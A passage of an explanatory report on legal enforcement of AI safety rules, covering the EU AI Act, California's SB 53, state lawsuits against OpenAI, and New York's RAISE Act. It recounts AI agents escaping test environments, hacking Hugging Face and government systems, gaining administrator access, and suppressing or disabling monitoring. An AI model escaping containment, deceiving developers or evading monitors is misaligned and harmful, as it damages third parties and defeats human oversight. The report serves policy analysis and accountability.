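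Scannell's side can respond that a developer has until release to meet its duty to deal with risks that arise in development, and may have no such duty if it never releases the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told AFP that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. On that reading, the Commission could fine a company that released a model in the EU without fixing the fault behind an escape, but not one that abandoned the model.

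Article 2's exemption for testing does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An unplanned escape fits that definition poorly, even though Hugging Face's systems were real. The exemption also ends on release, so a developer could not rely on it for a model that was already on the EU market when the break-in happened, even if its staff were running a test at the time.

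Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He traces the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale. The Commission's case under the text is arguable but uncertain, and only the Court of Justice can settle it. A ruling would also matter to other developers, such as Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

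Even if the Commission is right about testing, the developers could argue that it cannot punish conduct that ended before 2 August, when its power to fine model providers began to apply. The RubyGems incident happened in May and the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August, such as a missing report or an insecure test environment.

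None of this would protect a developer that lied in its reply. The Commission can request any information it needs to assess compliance, which plausibly includes the facts that determine whether the Act applies. A provider with other models on the EU market would find it especially hard to argue that questions about its security and testing fall outside the Act.

### What would have to happen before a fine

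Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had not announced any breaches or penalties. Three days later, Euronews also reported requests but no findings. Euronews calls this an investigation, but AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before the Commission decides whether to open a formal investigation.

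If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can ask for more information or evaluate the models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. An evaluation would take time, and the Act does not require one before a fine. The Commission would have to open proceedings, let the developer respond to its preliminary findings, and establish that the infringement was intentional or negligent. To fine a developer for the break-ins, it would also have to win the argument about testing. The first fine could well be for a false answer to the Commission rather than an escape, because the Commission would mainly need to prove that the answer was false.

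The Commission could restrict a model without first imposing a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Regnier mentioned the power to recall models and said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Pandit doubts that a recall would prevent another escape, because a provider can say that it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promises under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wants regulators to spell out what they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

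Regnier says the Act has already made companies hand over information, but he declined to tell AFP what they had supplied. An EU official, speaking anonymously to the agency, admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

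## California's SB 53: a $1 million cap and three complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation but does not say what counts as one violation. No court has had to decide this, because California has not publicly sought a penalty under the law. The closest thing to a test case is a set of accusations by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, about three models that OpenAI released between February and September 2026. OpenAI disputes all of the accusations.

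### Who owes the penalty, and for what

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalises large frontier developers for missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow their own frameworks. The summary at the head of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes the penalty too broadly, as one for "noncompliance" in general. For example, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year, but the section doesn't list skipping the review as a violation. The state could therefore penalise it only if the framework itself promises a yearly review, as OpenAI's does.

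SB 53 requires the penalty to depend on the severity of the violation but gives judges no criteria for assessing severity. California's antitrust law has the same $1 million maximum, and *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* requires courts to consider factors including how serious and persistent the misconduct was and how long it lasted. A judge in an SB 53 case could presumably borrow these factors.

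Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, whereas the antitrust law also lets district attorneys sue. If the attorney general decides against a case, no city, rival company or campaign group can bring it.

Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but three of the four kinds of incident count only if death, injury or catastrophic harm actually occurs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

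That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests. It applies only to the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception is exempt only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation measured how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. If the models deceived OpenAI to escape, the attorney general could argue that the company had to report it.

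### How $10 million became $1 million

An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the cut to $1 million among a group of amendments, most of which weakened the bill. The amendments also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models used internally and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

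Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, had already lost one AI safety bill to a veto by Governor Gavin Newsom. KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after legislators softened it to overcome industry resistance. Wiener told KQED that he had "worked very hard with the governor" on a bill that would be meaningful and that Newsom would sign. That explains why the bill was softened, but not why the penalty fell by 90%. Not all developers opposed the bill, since Anthropic supported it.

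After the cut, it matters much more how violations are counted. California would now have to prove ten violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to collect what it could have collected for one under the earlier version.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), described it as the first launch that OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. A model at this level removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which used hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and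 multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached High, but could not rule it out.

To stop people from misusing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that divert suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The dispute concerns safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project claimed that the Preparedness Framework required these misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

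According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human help. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card.

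OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out a plan against its developer. But OpenAI relied on the system card for its clarification, and it published the card with the model. According to Nolan, the framework itself requires the safeguards for high cybersecurity risk. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Because OpenAI called its statement a clarification, it can't easily argue that the release followed a revised framework.

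OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used substitute measures, yet it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

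OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher is a vice-president of the Midas Project, but she cites two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who also found the framework's wording unambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed, but he is not neutral either because Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors. Even so, the Midas Project probably has the better argument on the wording.

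An honest misreading would be at most a partial defence. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it might protect OpenAI's claim in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It would not excuse OpenAI for omitting a safeguard that its framework required, although a judge might consider the violation less severe.

The accusation also rests on the assumption that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework in February. It presumably was, since SB 53 already required OpenAI to have a published framework. In May, however, OpenAI designated a new document as its framework under the law.

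### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk levels

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of publishing no risk levels under this framework for any of its major launches since May. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, lists the launches as the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

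OpenAI replied that it complies with Californian law and publishes its results in system cards and safety frameworks. It had rated these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it still regards as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices meet legal requirements.

The framework describes three levels, which OpenAI calls tiers, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, although Capital reports that each of the four categories should receive a level from 1 to 3. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. It promises to review the tiers for each category when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and to estimate risks with them "where appropriate and practicable".

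OpenAI's framework also contains no express promise to publish each model's tier. OpenAI commits to documenting the results of its assessments and publishing "details" when a model launches. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring a large developer's transparency report to summarise the assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned a tier but left it out of the report, the attorney general could argue that the report was not a "compliant document". If OpenAI never considered the tiers, it probably departed from its framework.

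The missing tier makes little difference for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework and reports that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The newer framework describes Tier 3 in almost the same terms, so a reader can work out the tier. A court might well treat the omission as minor.

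The accusation is stronger on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for this risk from which a reader could infer the tier. Astra's documents discuss human control of the model and describe real-time monitoring for misaligned behaviour, but they do not give a tier. The tiers differ substantially. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios, while a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. At Tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI could answer that the framework describes most of these tiers as "exploratory", but the company's models had escaped from tests that summer, which made the information especially relevant.

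The Midas Project also complained that outsiders could not check whether Astra had the safeguards that the framework requires at its tier. Publishing the tier would not have made this possible, because the framework does not list the safeguards for each tier. It provides only for measures tailored to the model's capability and deployment "as appropriate".

### From $3 million to $26 million

Capital reports that the Midas Project alleges breaches on at least three occasions in 2026, but the article describes four launches, including GPT-5.3-Codex. Both figures can be right if the preview and full release of GPT-5.6 count as one model. The preview might not count separately because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation is not deployment under the law.

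The penalty clause refers to failure to publish "a compliant document", so a single report with several omissions is probably one violation. A developer that published neither its framework nor its transparency report would commit two. But one omission can fall under two parts of the clause. If OpenAI's framework required it to publish a loss-of-control tier, omitting the tier could both make the report non-compliant and violate the framework. SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally, which would help the state argue for two violations, although a judge might refuse to punish the same omission twice.

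The maximum for the Midas Project's accusations therefore depends heavily on the method of counting:

| Method | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for each model | 3 | $3 million |
| One for each launch | 4 | $4 million |
| Two for each launch | 8 | $8 million |
| Two for each missing risk level, and two for GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | $26 million |

The third method counts a framework breach and a misleading statement for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a defective report and a framework breach for each later launch. The widest method treats four levels as missing from each of the three later launches and counts each missing level as both a report defect and a framework breach. With the same two violations for GPT-5.3-Codex, the total is 26. That total is hard to justify, because the framework has no levels for harmful manipulation and each launch's omissions were in a single set of documents.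 A maximum between $3 million and $8 million is more realistic, and the actual penalty would be lower if the court considered the breaches minor.

If SB 53 counted each day of a breach as a separate violation, a 100-day breach could lead to $100 million in penalties. California's AI Transparency Act, a law on identifying AI-generated content, does count this way. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, each day is a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty. SB 53 has no similar sentence, which is good evidence that its $1 million maximum does not apply anew each day.

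These figures exclude a further accusation from July. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the models that attacked Hugging Face appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before development can continue. By then OpenAI had designated the other framework under SB 53, so the state would find it harder to penalise a breach of the Preparedness Framework.

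The Midas Project cannot sue for any of these sums. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general unfair competition and nuisance law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Press accounts of the suit mention no claim for an SB 53 penalty.

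### The incentive to write a vague plan

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes specific promises risky. The law also requires them to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. In its framework, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could release a model without consulting any and still comply with that sentence. If it had promised an outside evaluation before every release, skipping one could cost it up to $1 million.

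Outsiders can check a company's promise more easily when it is precise. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but critics could still compare the score with the published limit, which they could not have done if xAI had only promised to ensure "appropriate honesty".

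Developers can keep their detailed promises in a document that the law does not require them to follow. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI now also has two documents. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework, it said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex rested on the Preparedness Framework, so it would be harder to bring today.

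Strict promises can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger could force the company to slow down while its rivals continued. He did not believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a developer under this pressure might interpret an unclear result in its own favour, and the penalty for breaking a framework slightly increases the pressure.

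SB 53 sets some limits on how vague a framework can be. The framework must address all ten of the law's subjects, so a page of general principles would probably not comply. This is a low standard, since the developer only has to describe its approach. Johnston summarised the law's demands as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A developer that weakens its plan must publish and justify the change, which lets critics object but does not prevent the change.

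The ban on false statements is probably the more useful limit, because it also covers what developers claim about their voluntary policies. If a company announced that it had applied every safeguard in its voluntary policy to a new model but had skipped an important one, the announcement could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, even though SB 53 does not require the company to follow the policy. The state would still have to overcome the good-faith exception, and a promise about the future is harder to prove false than a claim about a finished test.

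European law gives OpenAI another reason to be specific. The company uses the same document as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice, and the AI Act requires adequate evaluations regardless of what a developer has promised.

Some people see flexibility as an advantage. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that officials should not write the technical rules, but she does not want the companies to write them either. Her model is American accounting, where an independent board of experts sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She doubts that compulsory audits alone would help, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it had complied. Fortune (2026)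 reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53.

### Employees as a source of evidence

The Midas Project found its evidence in public documents, which a developer can redact to protect trade secrets or security. Public documents cannot show whether OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy well, or whether the company ever assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. The employees who did that work would know, and SB 53 protects some of them if they tell the authorities.

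The protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from informing the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, and may not retaliate if they do. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to prove that the company broke the law.

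Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who reports a problem monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except that no report goes to an officer or director it accuses. This makes it harder for directors to claim they did not know about a skipped test.

An employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue. The employee has to show only that the whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the retaliation, for example a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

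SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps. Legislators removed contractors from it when they amended the bill, although some of the people who test models for dangerous capabilities work under contract. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, so an OpenAI employee would take a much greater risk by giving test records to the Midas Project than by giving them to the attorney general. The $1 million penalty also does not cover retaliation. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state has accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, but no court has yet ruled on the allegation.

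From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so a reader might learn that twelve employees had come forward in a year but not that eight of them worked for the same company. The original reports are exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 does not require the attorney general to disclose how many penalties the office considered or why it decided against them.

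## California's lawsuit against OpenAI under general consumer and nuisance law

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a test of its AI models that had ended in an attack on another company. It was the first state lawsuit over such an attack, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The case, People v. OpenAI, relies on two laws much older than SB 53, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Under these laws the state could obtain a court order on how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 does not provide.

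### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the test involved GPT-5.6 and what OpenAI called an "even more capable pre-release model". The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Hundreds of these agents, about 700 according to IBTimes UK, left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

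OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experience "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

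Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also criticises OpenAI for removing the safeguards built into its public models. That criticism is weaker, because hacking tests require a model that does not refuse. However, a developer that removes refusals depends on isolation and monitoring to keep the test safe.

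In the lawsuit, the California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Some allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

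### From letters to a lawsuit

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They told the company to preserve its records and protect employees who reported harmful conduct. They also told it to stop this kind of testing until it could show that it could test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A letter cannot compel a company to do any of this. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a press release of 24 August, announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence.

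In September Bonta said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates his subpoena to that month, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. Bonta's complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural, so both dates may be right.

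OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

IBTimes UK points out that the 80 cases are ones OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and a developer can lose control of an agent that never breaks into anything. A broader definition might give a much larger number. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*.

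If Bonta's account is right, American enforcement is weak at this stage. The European Commission can fine a model provider for an incomplete answer, whereas California's attorney general generally has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. A lawsuit offers another way to get the information, because each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and a judge can punish a refusal. Access to OpenAI's test records may be the most useful early result of the lawsuit.

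Bonta sued even though California profits from the AI industry. The industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### What California has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The practices Bonta challenges include "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight" (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

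Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public. The company said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but Bonta alleges that it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

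The Unfair Competition Law is stricter than SB 53 on false statements. The state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, so OpenAI could not rely on its good faith as it might under SB 53. The company might still argue that a phrase such as "robust monitoring" is too vague to be false.

The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law affects a community or a considerable number of people. A factory that pollutes a town's river is a typical example. Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers businesses, public institutions and anyone else who uses the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he objects to making the public bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

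The nuisance claim looks harder to win, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days and mainly harmed one company. Bonta answers that similar incidents have continued to come to light, so the danger has not passed. A court would also have to consider the social value of testing, which is how developers discover that a model is dangerous.

### Why the caption does not cite SB 53

The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, where the Unfair Competition Law begins, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on the abatement of public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because violating another statute can count as an unlawful business practice. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention SB 53 as a basis for that claim.

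Bonta's reasons for suing under the two older laws have to be inferred. The most important was probably that these laws, unlike SB 53, let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works.

The July attack is also a poor fit for SB 53, since OpenAI may not have had to report it under that law. Fortune reports that in August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The request suggests that OpenAI thought SB 53 did not already clearly contain these rules.

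Precedent may also have mattered, because Californian courts have interpreted the Unfair Competition Law for decades, whereas SB 53 is untested in court. Bonta could try to add an SB 53 claim later, for instance if OpenAI's records showed that it had ignored a promise in its published framework.

### Counting violations at $2,500 each

The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The two defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

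The Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as one violation, so judges choose a unit that suits the case. In People v. Johnson & Johnson, about the misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted individual brochures, instruction leaflets and other communications, and found about 275,000 violations of this law and the state's false advertising law. The judge could have imposed $2,500 for each but chose $1,250, for a total of about $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court removed the penalties for spoken sales pitches, because the state had not proved what the sales staff said, and upheld the remaining $302 million.

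A recent New Mexico case against Meta led to a similar sum by a similar method. The jury found 75,000 violations of state law, and the $375 million penalty works out to $5,000 per violation, the state maximum, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

For OpenAI, the choice of unit could change the maximum penalty more than ten-thousandfold:

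| One violation for each | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Misleading statement received, at New Mexico's total | 75,000 | $187.5 million | $375 million |
| Misleading statement received, if a million Californians saw one | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

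The last two rows are illustrations, since nobody has established how many people read OpenAI's claims about its testing. But if the court counts misleading statements, as in the pelvic mesh case, the total penalty could far exceed anything realistic under SB 53. The penalty stays close to SB 53's cap for a single violation if the court counts only escapes, and a judge might well treat 700 agents acting together as one attack.

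The upper figures are still unlikely. A judge must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's wealth, and can impose much less than the maximum. The pelvic mesh appeal also shows that the state needs evidence of each communication it counts. Bonta says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency. A company that withholds records from the state makes its violations harder to count, at least until a judge orders it to hand over the records.

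### Profits, abatement and an order on testing

The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property that it acquired through unfair competition and to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. These profits would be hard to calculate because an experimental model earns nothing during testing. The state would have to trace later sales to the unsafe testing or show that OpenAI's safety claims won it customers.

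Abatement means removing a nuisance, and a court can make the defendant pay for it. In New Mexico, the $567 million abatement order against Meta was larger than the jury's penalty. Reports of the California case give no figure for abatement, and it is less clear what the money would fund. It might pay for outside investigators to trace what OpenAI's agents did on other people's systems.

An injunction could affect OpenAI more than any of these payments. According to Engadget, the order Bonta wants would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments. A judge might, for example, require an independent check of the test environment before every high-risk test, and a staff member who could stop the test at any time. SB 53 lets OpenAI choose its own precautions, but an injunction would impose them, even for models it never released.

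A judge can hold a company that disobeys an injunction in contempt, so OpenAI could not just pay a penalty and carry on. California also has a separate penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction against unfair competition, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. At that rate, a year of defiance would cost only about $2.2 million, so the threat of contempt would matter more. The order might also delay new models if OpenAI had to rebuild its test environments first.

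A badly drafted order could lead OpenAI to test its models less or make the tests less useful. Neither of the laws in the caption requires OpenAI to test for dangerous capabilities. If the order made such tests very slow or expensive, the company might run fewer of them, and SB 53 might not prevent that. An order that forced OpenAI to keep its models' refusals switched on would make hacking tests nearly useless. Rules on isolation and monitoring would avoid that problem, but a judge would need expert help to write them and to check that OpenAI complied.

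### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

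The objection that OpenAI has been singled out has some basis. Anthropic and Google have disclosed intrusions by their own models, and Bonta was examining Anthropic in September, but he has sued only OpenAI. A company usually cannot excuse an unfair practice because its rivals do the same. OpenAI could still cite the intrusions by Anthropic's and Google's models to argue that nobody yet knew how to contain such agents reliably, which would weaken the claim that the attack was foreseeable.

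Pusateri's account of OpenAI's openness answers only part of Bonta's accusation. Reuters reports that OpenAI promised in September to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". But OpenAI still chooses what to include in the reports it publishes, and Bonta wants information about every incident the company knows of. Reuters also reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

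The case could also make developers more guarded. Bonta uses OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control against the company, and treats its years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew of the danger. Another developer's lawyers might advise it to count fewer incidents and give fewer warnings. Subpoenas reduce this incentive only if companies must answer them fully.

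No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter the following Sunday, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The reports do not mention a request for a temporary order, so OpenAI may not face court-imposed rules on testing until the case ends or settles.

### Florida's request for outside approval

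Florida has asked for a faster and more drastic order. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. He accused them of knowingly marketing an unsafe product to the public, including children. The suit followed a review of ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but a judge there returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

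On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. He argued that OpenAI is unable to regulate its own technology properly (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He wants the court to stop the company from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. His five other requests concern ChatGPT's users and include a ban on offering the product to minors in Florida (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

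The first request would amount to a licensing system for a single company. It goes beyond both SB 53, which does not require approval for a new model, and the secure testing that California wants. Press accounts of the motion do not identify the third party or the standard it would apply, and a judge would have to settle both before such an order could work.

Uthmeier supports the request with statements by OpenAI's leaders. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. In his motion, Uthmeier describes OpenAI as asking the government to "tie them to the mast".

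He argues that he only has to show a "clear legal right" to the order, which he can do by proving that he is likely to win the case. Even on that test, he has to connect a ban on developing models with a lawsuit that is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. The state law he relies on also provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would bind OpenAI elsewhere. This would be less of a problem for a Californian court, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

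OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and was willing to work with Florida on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge would decide whether to grant the injunction. A Wall Street Journal article from late October, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, mentions the request but no ruling.

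## New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's audit law and federal proposals

When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed penalties ten times as high as these and also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct. Repeat offenders will still face higher maximum penalties than under California's SB 53, which caps every violation at $1 million.

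### First and later violations

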